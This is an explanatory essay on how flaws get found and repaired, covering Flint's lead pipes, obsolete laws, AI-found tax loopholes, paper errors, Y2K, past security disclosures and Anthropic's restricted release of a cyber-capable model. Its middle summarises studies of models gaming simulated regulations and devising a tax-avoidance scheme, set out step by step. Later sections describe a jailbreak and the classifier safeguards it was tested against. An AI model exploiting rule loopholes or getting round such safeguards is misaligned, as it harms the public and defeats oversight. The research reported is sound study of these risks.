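In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials didn't treat the water properly, so it corroded the pipes and carried lead into homes. Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water mains. Officials knew that the city had lead service lines, but not where they were. The city's records included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards from the water department's basement. When crews checked 1,489 lines that the records listed as copper, about a quarter were not copper throughout.

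Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe a statistical model for choosing where to dig. Digging up a copper line cost about $2,500 and replacing a hazardous one about $5,000, so the city could save a lot by leaving copper in the ground. The method repeats four steps:

1. The model estimates each home's chance of having a hazardous line, made of lead or galvanised steel. It uses the home's age, value and location, the city's records, and the results of earlier digs. Where a neighbourhood has had few digs, the estimate leans on the citywide pattern.
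2. Crews inspect some homes with a hydrovac, which loosens the soil with a jet of water and sucks it away, for as little as $250. They favour homes about which the model is unsure, because those results improve the predictions most.
3. Replacement crews go to the homes with the highest estimated chance.
4. Researchers add the new results and run the model again.

The cheap inspections also corrected a bias in the early data. The first digs were at homes that officials already suspected, and 165 of 171 found lead. Predictions based on those digs alone would have exaggerated the amount of lead elsewhere. The model was right about 91.6% of the 1,606 homes that the researchers had held back for testing.

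In 2017, crews dug at 8,833 homes and replaced hazardous lines at 6,228 of them, or 70.5%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The city then hired AECOM, an engineering company, which set aside the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, crews had dug at another 10,531 homes and found hazardous lines at 1,567, or 14.9%. At the costs above, each replacement came to about $6,000 in 2017 and $19,300 in 2018, including the digs that found no hazardous lines. Reburying copper pipes cost $19.4 million, according to Water Online (2019), which would have paid for nearly 3,900 replacements.

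Some of that drop would have happened anyway. The 2017 crews worked in the areas with the most lead, and every pipe they replaced left fewer to find. Abernethy and colleagues also concede that the model had less influence on replacements than on inspections, because replacements were politically harder. The figures for individual wards are better evidence. The model predicted lead at about 80% of homes in the Fifth Ward, where crews dug only 163 times between January and August 2018 and found lead 156 times. In the Second Ward, where the model predicted one of the lowest rates, they dug 1,220 times and found lead 46 times.

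The city had political reasons for digging where it did. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and residents complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe but not theirs. AECOM's project manager doubted that people would trust a computer model. The hydrovac had also missed lead in some lines that seemed to be copper, so the city stopped using it and returned to full excavation.

A March 2019 court settlement required Flint to use the model again, according to BlueConduit, which sells such predictions. MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* reports that the hit rate then rose to 70%.

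Flint still ended up digging almost everywhere. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews inspected the last line on 31 July 2026, after excavating at 31,930 addresses. They had replaced 11,600 lines, cut off and capped 1,380, and found copper at the other 18,950. Once the city had promised everyone proof of what their pipes were made of, the model could only change the order of the digging. That order still mattered to families who drank water from lead pipes while crews dug up copper ones elsewhere.

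Flint finished looking for hazardous pipes, so its final count can be used to check earlier estimates of how many were hidden, which isn't possible with software. In 2016, the researchers estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing. The final count was 12,980, though the estimate may have included more vacant homes. By early 2019, with data from far more digs, they estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 hazardous lines remained. Subtracting the lines already replaced from the final count leaves roughly 5,000, so the later estimate was about right.

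Flint's water became much safer long before the digging to replace its lead pipes ended. The city went back to Detroit's water supply after 18 months, and its tests have met the federal limit for lead since July 2016, according to EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026), a notice from Michigan's environment department. Switching the supply resembles isolating a vulnerable computer that nobody can patch yet. Unlike the computer's owner, Flint could warn everyone immediately, because attackers can do little with a list of lead pipes.

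### Laws that nobody has cleared away

Obsolete provisions build up in law much as old code builds up in software. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislators gain more from passing new laws than from maintaining old ones, and that no institution has the job of finding provisions that no longer work. In the 1980s, the US Justice Department spent two years trying to count the crimes defined in federal law and gave up.

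AI has made such searches cheap. San Francisco's codes and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words. STARA, an AI tool from Stanford University, found 528 requirements in them for city departments to write reports, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The city had about 177 such requirements in 2000. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, says one research task took the tool 20 minutes and cost about 86 cents, compared with at least eight hours and $3,000 for two people.

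The tool's search took minutes, but city lawyers then had to ask each department which reports were useless. Of the 488 requirements they could amend, the lawyers proposed deleting 140 and changing 34. One of the 140 called for regular reports on newspaper racks that the city had already removed. The lawyers left the other 64% alone, often because someone still needed the report. The work led to an ordinance of more than 350 pages, which needed legislators' votes.

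Stanford researchers have scanned 500 million words of law from all 50 US states, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). New York law still requires reports on "subversive" teachers, although the Supreme Court found the measure unconstitutional in 1967. In July 2026, the state's governor ordered agencies to look for outdated requirements.

Skipping the consultation can cause harm. Ho and colleagues report that the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, used an AI tool to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The government cancelled at least two dozen contracts because of the tool's output, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

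Ho and colleagues propose clearing the federal backlog through a commission that would prepare large packages of repairs for Congress to accept or reject without amendment. This would save legislators time, just as bundling software patches saves users from updating repeatedly. But legislators could miss one harmful deletion among hundreds, and if they did spot it, they would have to reject the whole package to stop it.

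### Loopholes that are legal to use

Bruce Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) compares tax loopholes to software vulnerabilities, because in both cases the rules allow something their designers didn't intend. An intruder who exploits a software flaw usually commits a crime, but a taxpayer who uses a loophole may not, since people are free to reduce their tax by legal means. In the US, a taxpayer who discloses a doubtful strategy can often avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in law, even if a court would reject it.

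Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed an AI system called Shelter Check in 2022. According to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), it is meant to let researchers, the IRS, Congress and the courts find tax avoidance schemes before accountants and lawyers do.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models could work out tax schemes. They reconstructed 36 known schemes and gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the steps. A tax expert judged 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview fully workable, and seven of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

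One of o1-preview's schemes seemed to be new. Suppose an investment fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses $100 and the other gains $100. A taxpayer who owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing bet claims $90 of the loss. Other investors then put in enough money to shrink the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund sells the winning bet, the taxpayer reports only $10 of the gain. The tax return shows a net loss of $80, although the two bets cancelled out.

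Although the expert gave the scheme the top grade, Blair-Stanek and colleagues write in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) that it would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report using it. They present the scheme as a warning about what later models might find.

The models were much worse at checking schemes than at suggesting them. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could no longer work. Three newer models still judged between 12 and 20 of them potentially viable. Their grades for AI-written schemes also agreed poorly with the expert's. Software has tools such as AddressSanitizer that confirm a memory error automatically, but the final test of a tax scheme is a court case. Until then, checking depends on specialists, many of whom charge more than $1,000 an hour. Specialists needed at least nine hours to reconstruct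 and verify each known scheme.

An alternative is to translate tax rules into a formal model that a computer can search systematically, as the prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) does. But people have to translate the law first, and a mistake in the translation could suggest a false loophole or hide a real one.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of rules. It rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model trained to get the best outcome under those rules rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a real one. Without that training, the same model still found 54% when sampled many times. These results may overstate how well models find new loopholes, because news reports about the old ones could have been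 in the training data. Another language model ran the simulations, so a high score isn't proof that a strategy would work in a real economy.

Flaws in laws are harder to report and fix privately than flaws in software. Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the maintainer, who can write a patch in secret. Someone who finds a tax loophole can tell the IRS, but the IRS can only act within the powers Congress has given it. If the fault is in the statute, Congress has to change it, and anyone can read the bill while the loophole is still open. Legislators can limit the rush to use the loophole by making the change apply from the day they announce it. A court can reject a scheme without a new law, but only after someone has used it, the authorities have noticed, and the case has gone to trial.

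Some secrecy is still possible. The IRS publishes a list of abusive schemes but leaves out the details needed to copy them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 reconstructions, partly to keep the rest from people designing tax shelters, and gave the full set to IRS researchers. But most people with the skill to find loopholes can earn more by selling them to clients than by reporting them.

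A legal patch can also create new loopholes, because it adds conditions and exceptions that people can exploit. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, each new rule pushed the search towards subtler loopholes. In terms of Faghani's model, closing loopholes then adds to the inflow of new flaws, and a legislature could keep working through its backlog and never clear it.

### Mistakes in published papers

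In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 AI papers from two leading conferences and a journal. They asked it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. One copy of the model searched for them, and another tried to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. One paper described a data set of about 300,000 pairs of phrases as containing 30 million.

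The researchers who built the system checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and judged 263 of them, or 83.2%, to be real. If that rate held for all 2,500 papers, about 9,700 of the 11,650 flagged mistakes would be real and almost 2,000 would be false alarms. But the 316 came from 60 papers that the system had marked as having a potentially serious mistake. The rate could be different for ordinary papers or with stricter judges.

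To measure what the system missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues planted 713 errors that undermined papers' main claims. GPT-5, the best model they tried, located 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but both show that these tools' failure to find errors was weak evidence that a paper was correct. Newer models may do better.

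Most of the real mistakes were minor. Human checkers considered 86 of the 263 potentially serious, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. The AI system had rated 62 of those 86 as serious. An editor who looked only at the findings it rated serious would have missed the other 24, more than a quarter of the potentially serious mistakes.

The number of mistakes is also growing. At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It rose even when the system read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation. Submissions to ICLR, the other conference, grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

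### Checking a 15,000-page proof

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, under human direction, took 24 days to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

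When a step won't pass in Lean, the fault may lie in the translation rather than the original. Most of the problems the agents found in the published work were minor, such as typos, wrong entries in tables, and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The project drew on 715 papers and books, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so there was about one such departure for every 21 works.

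The most serious flaw concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list of simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof published in 1986 relied on a false statement, to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof. The flaw went uncorrected for 40 years, but it did not make the conclusions of the many other mathematicians who relied on the theorem wrong.

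The Lean proof settles the theorem but doesn't correct the old articles. Mathematicians can safely use the theorem itself, but anyone who relies on the false statement from the 1986 proof could make a new error, so that article still needs a correction.

Computer checking can also stop flaws from reaching publication. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

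### Too many corrections for a journal

Journals usually correct one paper at a time. An author or reader reports a mistake, an editor decides whether it matters, and the journal prints a notice in a later issue. The mathematics magazine *Plus* points out that specialists will hear of the correction but outsiders probably won't. The notice doesn't change copies already downloaded or later papers that relied on the mistake.

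This procedure would be hard to apply to the findings of Bianchi and colleagues. If each flagged mistake took one hour to check, the 2,500 papers would take 11,650 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person. The papers' authors would have to do much of it, and some have left research or died. AI could draft many of the corrections, since the system proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes, but someone would still have to identify the incorrect fixes.

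Mathematicians have an older alternative to separate notices. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues keep a running list of mistakes in their series of books and thank 18 people by name for finding some of them. Axiom plans to publish a similar list for the whole classification after consulting experts. A single list is quicker to produce than dozens of notices, but it helps only readers who know about it. Journals could link each affected article to its entry and save formal notices for mistakes that change a result. Editors would then spend little time on minor mistakes, and readers would see a warning on the article itself.

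### What decides the speed of repair

| | Software | Pipes | Laws | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may fix it | The maintainer, or the owner of the code | The water utility, with access to the property | A legislature, regulator or court | The authors and the journal |
| Is secrecy possible? | Often, until the patch comes out | Yes, but it harms residents | Only in part, because lawmaking is public | Yes, but it mostly harms readers |
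| How a fix takes effect | On each machine that installs it | One pipe at a time | For everyone covered, from a set date | As readers learn of the correction |
| What a wrong fix costs | An outage, or a hole that stays open | A wasted dig, or lead left in place | Lost services or a new loophole | A new error, or doubt about a sound result |
| Who gains from delay | Attackers | Whoever has to pay for the digging | Users of the loophole and their advisers | Authors who would lose a result |

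Changing a law has one advantage over patching software, because nobody has to install the change. Once a legislature closes a loophole, the change applies to everyone it covers, including people who have never heard of it. But getting a legislature to act is slow, especially when people who profit from the loophole can lobby to keep it. Attackers who exploit software flaws also profit from delay, but they have no say in when a patch is released.

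A correction to a published paper may be easy to write but hard to get to readers. Replacing a pipe takes the same labour however easily flaws are found or fixes drafted. A city with crews for 6,000 replacements a year benefits from a better list of pipes to replace only until the list is good enough to keep those crews busy, after which it needs more crews.

Secrecy is much less useful outside software. It protects people when someone else could use the flaw against them, as with a software vulnerability or a profitable tax scheme. When the flaw is a lead pipe or a wrong formula, early publication lets people protect themselves, so a 90-day embargo would only prolong the harm.

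### Discoveries that have happened and ones still predicted

Large bursts of discovery have already happened in software, in dead provisions of law and in research papers. For tax loopholes, a burst is still a prediction. The public evidence consists of one apparently new scheme that would probably fail in court, and simulations in which models mostly rediscovered old ones. But tax advisers keep profitable schemes confidential, so a burst could begin without outsiders noticing. An early sign might be taxpayers having to report more unfamiliar schemes to the IRS.

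Discoveries of flaws in physical structures such as bridges and dams will probably grow with inspection budgets rather than jump whenever a better AI model comes out. An AI agent can search a copy of a program a thousand times for the price of the computing, while in Flint each look at a buried pipe cost at least $250 and needed a crew with a truck. Flint is not evidence of a coming burst of discoveries in physical structures, because its model ranked homes by their chance of having a defect that everyone already knew about, and did so years before the AI systems of 2026. The surge in discoveries of software flaws does, however, include the software that controls pumps and floodgates.

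## What Y2K and other mass repairs teach

In the 1990s, governments and companies around the world had to repair the same software flaw by the same date. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Repairing this Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted most of the money. If today's repairs succeed, there will be just as little visible evidence of what they prevented.

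### How two-digit years cause errors

Leaving out the century saved space when computer storage was expensive, and programmers didn't expect anyone to be using their programs by 2000. The shortcut caused no trouble until a program had to combine dates from both centuries. For example, a program might work out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the last two digits of the current year, which gives 39 in 1999 but −60 in 2000.

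Y2K errors appeared years before 2000 because many programs process future dates. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes an insurer that offered customers cover from 1996 to 1900. About 10% of Visa's card terminals couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999.

Programmers had talked about the Y2K problem since the 1980s. As with Flint's lead pipes, owners could know what the defect was without knowing where it was.

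### How organisations repaired them

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the office that audits the US government for Congress, told federal agencies how to organise the work:

1. List every system, with its owner, its links to other systems and whether its source code still exists.
2. Rank the systems by how badly a failure would disrupt the agency's work and how soon it would happen.
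3. Convert each system, replace it or retire it.
4. Test each changed system alone, then together with the systems it exchanges data with. GAO warned that testing might take more than half of the budget.
5. Prepare to carry on without the system, for example by processing payments by hand.

Organizations struggled even to list the systems they needed to check. The US Defense Department hadn't known how many critical systems it had, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Thomas, who led Y2K consulting at Deloitte & Touche, met 60 IT directors from one large British group. None was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, often because programmers had kept the latest versions in their own folders and then left.

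Programmers had two main ways to convert a system. They could expand every year to four digits, which solved the problem permanently but required matching changes in stored data and connected systems. Or they could use windowing, which kept two digits and added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 means 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 means 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper but only postponed the problem. A program with this rule fails in 2020, when it reads "20" as 1920, and a connected program with a different rule may read "30" as 2030 instead of 1930.

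Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor.

The work sped up as the date approached. Only 21% of the US government's critical systems were ready in May 1997, but 99.9% were by December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations, reported that automatic tools had also cut the cost of repairing business software from $1 or $2 per line in 1996 to a few cents.

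Some Y2K repairs broke working systems, as patches did at the NSA in November 2026. A telephone company's updated software filled Milwaukee's directory of government numbers with errors, and the company had to reprint that section. A faulty fix also stopped the Pentagon from processing intelligence satellite data when the year changed.

### What the repairs cost

Estimates of Y2K spending differ widely. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), written for the US Commerce Department, put American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. The Senate committee also cites an estimate of $150 billion to $225 billion for the US from Gartner, a consultancy that sold advice on the problem. The market research company International Data Corporation estimated $134 billion for the US and $320 billion for the world. A Newsweek journalist put the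 world total at $500 billion.

These totals overstate the extra cost, because some of the money went to replacing old systems that companies would soon have replaced anyway. Early estimates, however, were too low. The US government first estimated that fixing its own systems would cost $2.3 billion, according to testimony in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, and it ended up spending more than $8 billion.

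### The disclosure act of 1998

A company couldn't prepare properly without knowing whether its suppliers' products would work in 2000. But suppliers told the Senate Special Committee that they hesitated to share information because customers might sue them if it proved inaccurate. The U.S. Congress addressed that fear with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998).

If a company labelled a written statement as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", customers generally couldn't use it in court to prove that its contents were true. For example, if a lift manufacturer announced that one of its controllers would fail in 2000, a customer could still sue over the controller but would need other evidence of the fault.

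The act also protected companies that made honest mistakes. To win damages over a false statement, a customer had to prove that it was material and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. The customer needed "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

Until July 2001, competitors could cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Companies could also answer special requests from the government, which couldn't publish the answers or use them in a civil lawsuit.

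The act made it safer for a supplier to admit a problem. The supplier still had a reason to fix it, because contracts and warranties stayed in force and customers could still sue over faulty products.

### The dispute over the quiet outcome

The Senate committee found hundreds of reported problems in early 2000 but no serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. One of the worst known errors affected nine British hospitals, where software miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

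*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted and that, except for a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for failures and fixed them as they came. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country had no serious trouble. *Countdown to Year 2000 What You See Is What You Get* (Reid, 1999) cites a survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. In other surveys, over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K errors before 2000, yet the public had heard of almost none of them.

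Defenders of the repairs reply that those who did little benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers distributed patches worldwide, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out, and late starters could use better tools. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare, and that some operators switched to manual control for the night. This is a better explanation of how a small shop with standard software avoided trouble than of how a ministry with its own programs did, since no outside supplier would have patched those programs.

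Italy is also a weaker example than it seems. It spent $2.5 billion in 1999, according to IDC's figures, or $97 per telephone line, about half the American rate of $195. Bulgaria is a better example, since it spent only $2 per line. But telephone lines are a crude measure of how much a country depends on computers, and Bulgaria may have had less to repair.

### What would have settled it

We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs worked or the flaw was mostly harmless. To tell which, researchers would have needed to keep copies of a random sample of unrepaired systems, set their clocks forward, and record what failed and how long each failure took to fix. The Chrysler and Swedish tests show that some failures would have been serious, but people remember these cases because they were dramatic, so they don't show how common such failures would have been.

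A test by the food company Kraft is more informative because it includes the total number of devices checked. Kraft found date functions in about 83 of 832 industrial controllers, and 4% of those 83, or roughly three, had a problem. That is fewer than one in 200 of the controllers tested, though Kraft would have had to stop any production line it couldn't monitor.

Researchers could also have compared similar organisations that did and didn't make repairs, but that would have required honest reports of failures, and such reports were scarce. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis.

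Few people had a reason to investigate. A manager who argued for waiting would have taken the blame for any failure, while one who spent too much could say the spending had worked.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on the system. Suppose a repair costs $50,000, before or after a failure, and the chance of failure is 10%. If a failure would also cost $100,000 in lost business, waiting costs $15,000 on average, so the owner should wait. If it would cost $10 million in lost business, waiting costs about $1 million on average, so the owner should repair the system now. This calculation holds only if programmers are available when the system fails, and they might not be if thousands of systems fail in the same week.

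The evidence best supports a position between the two sides. Testing found dangerous errors in critical systems, so repairing those in advance was justified. Many ordinary systems could probably have waited. Computerworld reported that IDC itself estimated the world had overspent by about $70 billion, or 22% of IDC's worldwide total. That is a lot of waste, but much less than Quiggin's claim that most of the spending was wasted.

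Early tests on a random sample of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, might have saved owners some of the money they spent on equipment that had no Y2K problem. In late 1998, experts expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests a year later suggested 0.001%. For the world's roughly 7 billion embedded systems, that lowers the expected number of failures from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

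### How the AI backlog differs

| | Y2K | Flaws that AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | One known kind, in how programs handle dates | Many kinds, some of them unfamiliar |
| Deadline | A date that everyone knew | None, since an attack can come on any day |
| Adversary | None | Attackers look for the flaws that remain |
| End state | Each system can be tested with its clock set forward | No test shows that a system has no flaws left |
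| Ownership | Usually the organisation running the system, or its supplier | Often volunteers who have no contract with users |

Y2K repairs were less tidy than the table suggests. Some owners had lost their source code, and failures spread over several years. But programmers could stop adding two-digit years, so the stock of flaws shrank as they worked. The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center both closed within about two months of the date change. In the terms of Faghani's model, Y2K was a temporary shock with almost no permanent floor. New code will keep introducing flaws after the present surge, so handling them will require permanent staff.

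Delaying repairs was safer with Y2K because there was no adversary trying to exploit the flaw. A company can correct a bill dated 1900 the next day, but it can't take back stolen data. For Y2K, it was enough to rank systems by their importance to the business, but the ranking now also has to include how easily outsiders can reach each system. AI may make repairs cheaper next year, as automatic tools did in the 1990s, but an owner who waits for that remains open to attack in the meantime.

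Other lessons carry over with little change. Organisations still need an accurate list of their systems, more testing than they expect, and practice working without computers. They also need to control whom they bring in to help. GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for letting foreign nationals repair sensitive software without adequate controls, and a bank that hires 1,000 contractors to install patches takes a similar risk.

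The fixed date and pressure from auditors got executives' attention. Thomas reports that by 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients to get their critical systems certified or risk not having their accounts approved. Auditors could make similar demands about unpatched critical flaws, but without a common date they would have to base each deadline on how dangerous the flaw is.

The disclosure act needs more adaptation. Announcing that a product would fail in 2000 helped its users and gave attackers little, whereas announcing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers exploit it. But legal protection could still help companies share the results of testing a released patch, which would teach attackers little that the patch hadn't already revealed. A bank whose servers crashed after it installed a patch could warn other banks without fearing a lawsuit if it had wrongly blamed the patch.

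### The secret DNS repair of 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to corrupt the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS server accepted the first reply with the right identification number, and only 65,536 numbers were possible. His method made a server send query after query, so an attacker could keep guessing until the server accepted a false reply. Visitors to a bank's website could then end up on a copy run by thieves.

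Sixteen experts met at Microsoft in March to plan a repair, and many companies released patches together on 8 July. With the patches, servers also chose a random port (a numbered channel) for each question, which raised the number of combinations to as many as 4 billion. Details of the attack leaked 13 days after the release, and exploit code followed within days.

The secret lasted until the patches were ready, partly because the patches revealed so little about the flaw. Random ports defend against any attack that relies on guessing, so even an expert who studied the change couldn't easily tell which attack had prompted it. Developers can hide a flaw this way only when a general defence also fixes it, because a patch that adds one missing check shows where the mistake is. The plan also depended on nobody else publishing the same discovery for several months, which is harder to count on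 now, as the PHP flaws showed.

### Meltdown and Spectre in 2018

Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in computer processors that let a program read data it should not have been able to access. A Google researcher reported them to chip makers in June 2017, and other teams found them independently. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, after more than seven months of secrecy.

But Linux's developers had to make their changes in public, and outsiders noticed that they were unusual and hurried. After press reports, the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January, six days early. Large cloud providers had been preparing for months, while some smaller ones learned of the flaws when the public did.

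The fixes also slowed computers down, by as much as 25% in one of Intel's storage tests. Even with a 5% slowdown, a company with 1,000 fully used servers needs about 53 more to do the same work. On 22 January, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made machines restart unexpectedly.

Anyone who plans a long embargo should therefore expect it to end early. The companies could have prepared instructions for smaller providers in advance and at least sent them out as soon as the secret leaked. Those instructions would have needed to include how much the fix slows a computer down, since the owner of a computer that runs only trusted programs might reasonably decline a large slowdown.

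### Log4Shell in 2021

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw called Log4Shell that had been in it since 2013. Anyone who could get a certain piece of text into the record, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make the program download and run their code.

The maintainers soon released a fix, though they had to correct it several times. Users had a harder problem, because many didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. Google found that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of those in the main public collection. In more than 80% of them, Log4j was included through another component, so the developers might never have chosen it.

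The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, reported that one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, equivalent to about 18 people working full time for a year. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

A software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program, would have turned much of this search into a lookup. Y2K inventories usually listed only whole systems, which is too little detail to find a component several layers down. A bill of materials also needs updating whenever a supplier changes a component, so a one-off inventory like those of the 1990s soon goes out of date.

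## How restricted early access worked in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws nobody had reported yet. This differed from the DNS and Meltdown repairs, when a few companies got early warning of a single flaw in each case. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, is the best-documented case of staged release in cybersecurity.

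### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April and said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company had no safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses. It expected others to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to repair the most important software first.

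The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them. Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and many had already been doing so for several weeks.

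Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits pay for running the model, which can search code or draft patches, but only the $4 million in donations could pay maintainers to review the results. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for repairing open-source software, which also consists of credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

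The limits on what partners could share drew criticism. If a bank finds a flaw in a component that thousands of smaller companies use, those companies can protect themselves only if someone warns them. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy that month amid such pressure.

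On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### When the public got a comparable model

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the upgrade that Glasswing partners received that day, but it has more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests, and if they detect one related to cyberattacks, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers also cover biology and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic reported that they flagged requests, some of them harmless, in fewer than 5% of sessions.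 It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The launch partners had the model for 63 days before the public got a comparable one, or about three months if they started in March. The organisations that joined on 2 June had a week's lead. Partners kept an advantage after that, because only they could use the model without the cyber safeguards.

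Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak that essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

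The dispute shows why such safeguards are hard to design. A defender would ask an AI to fix every flaw in a program, but an attacker could use the same answer to find the flaws.

Defenders lost access along with everyone else. The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of them two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so partners could presumably have kept using the older model, but a company that had built its search for flaws around Mythos 5 would have had to stop suddenly.

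### OpenAI's wider programmes

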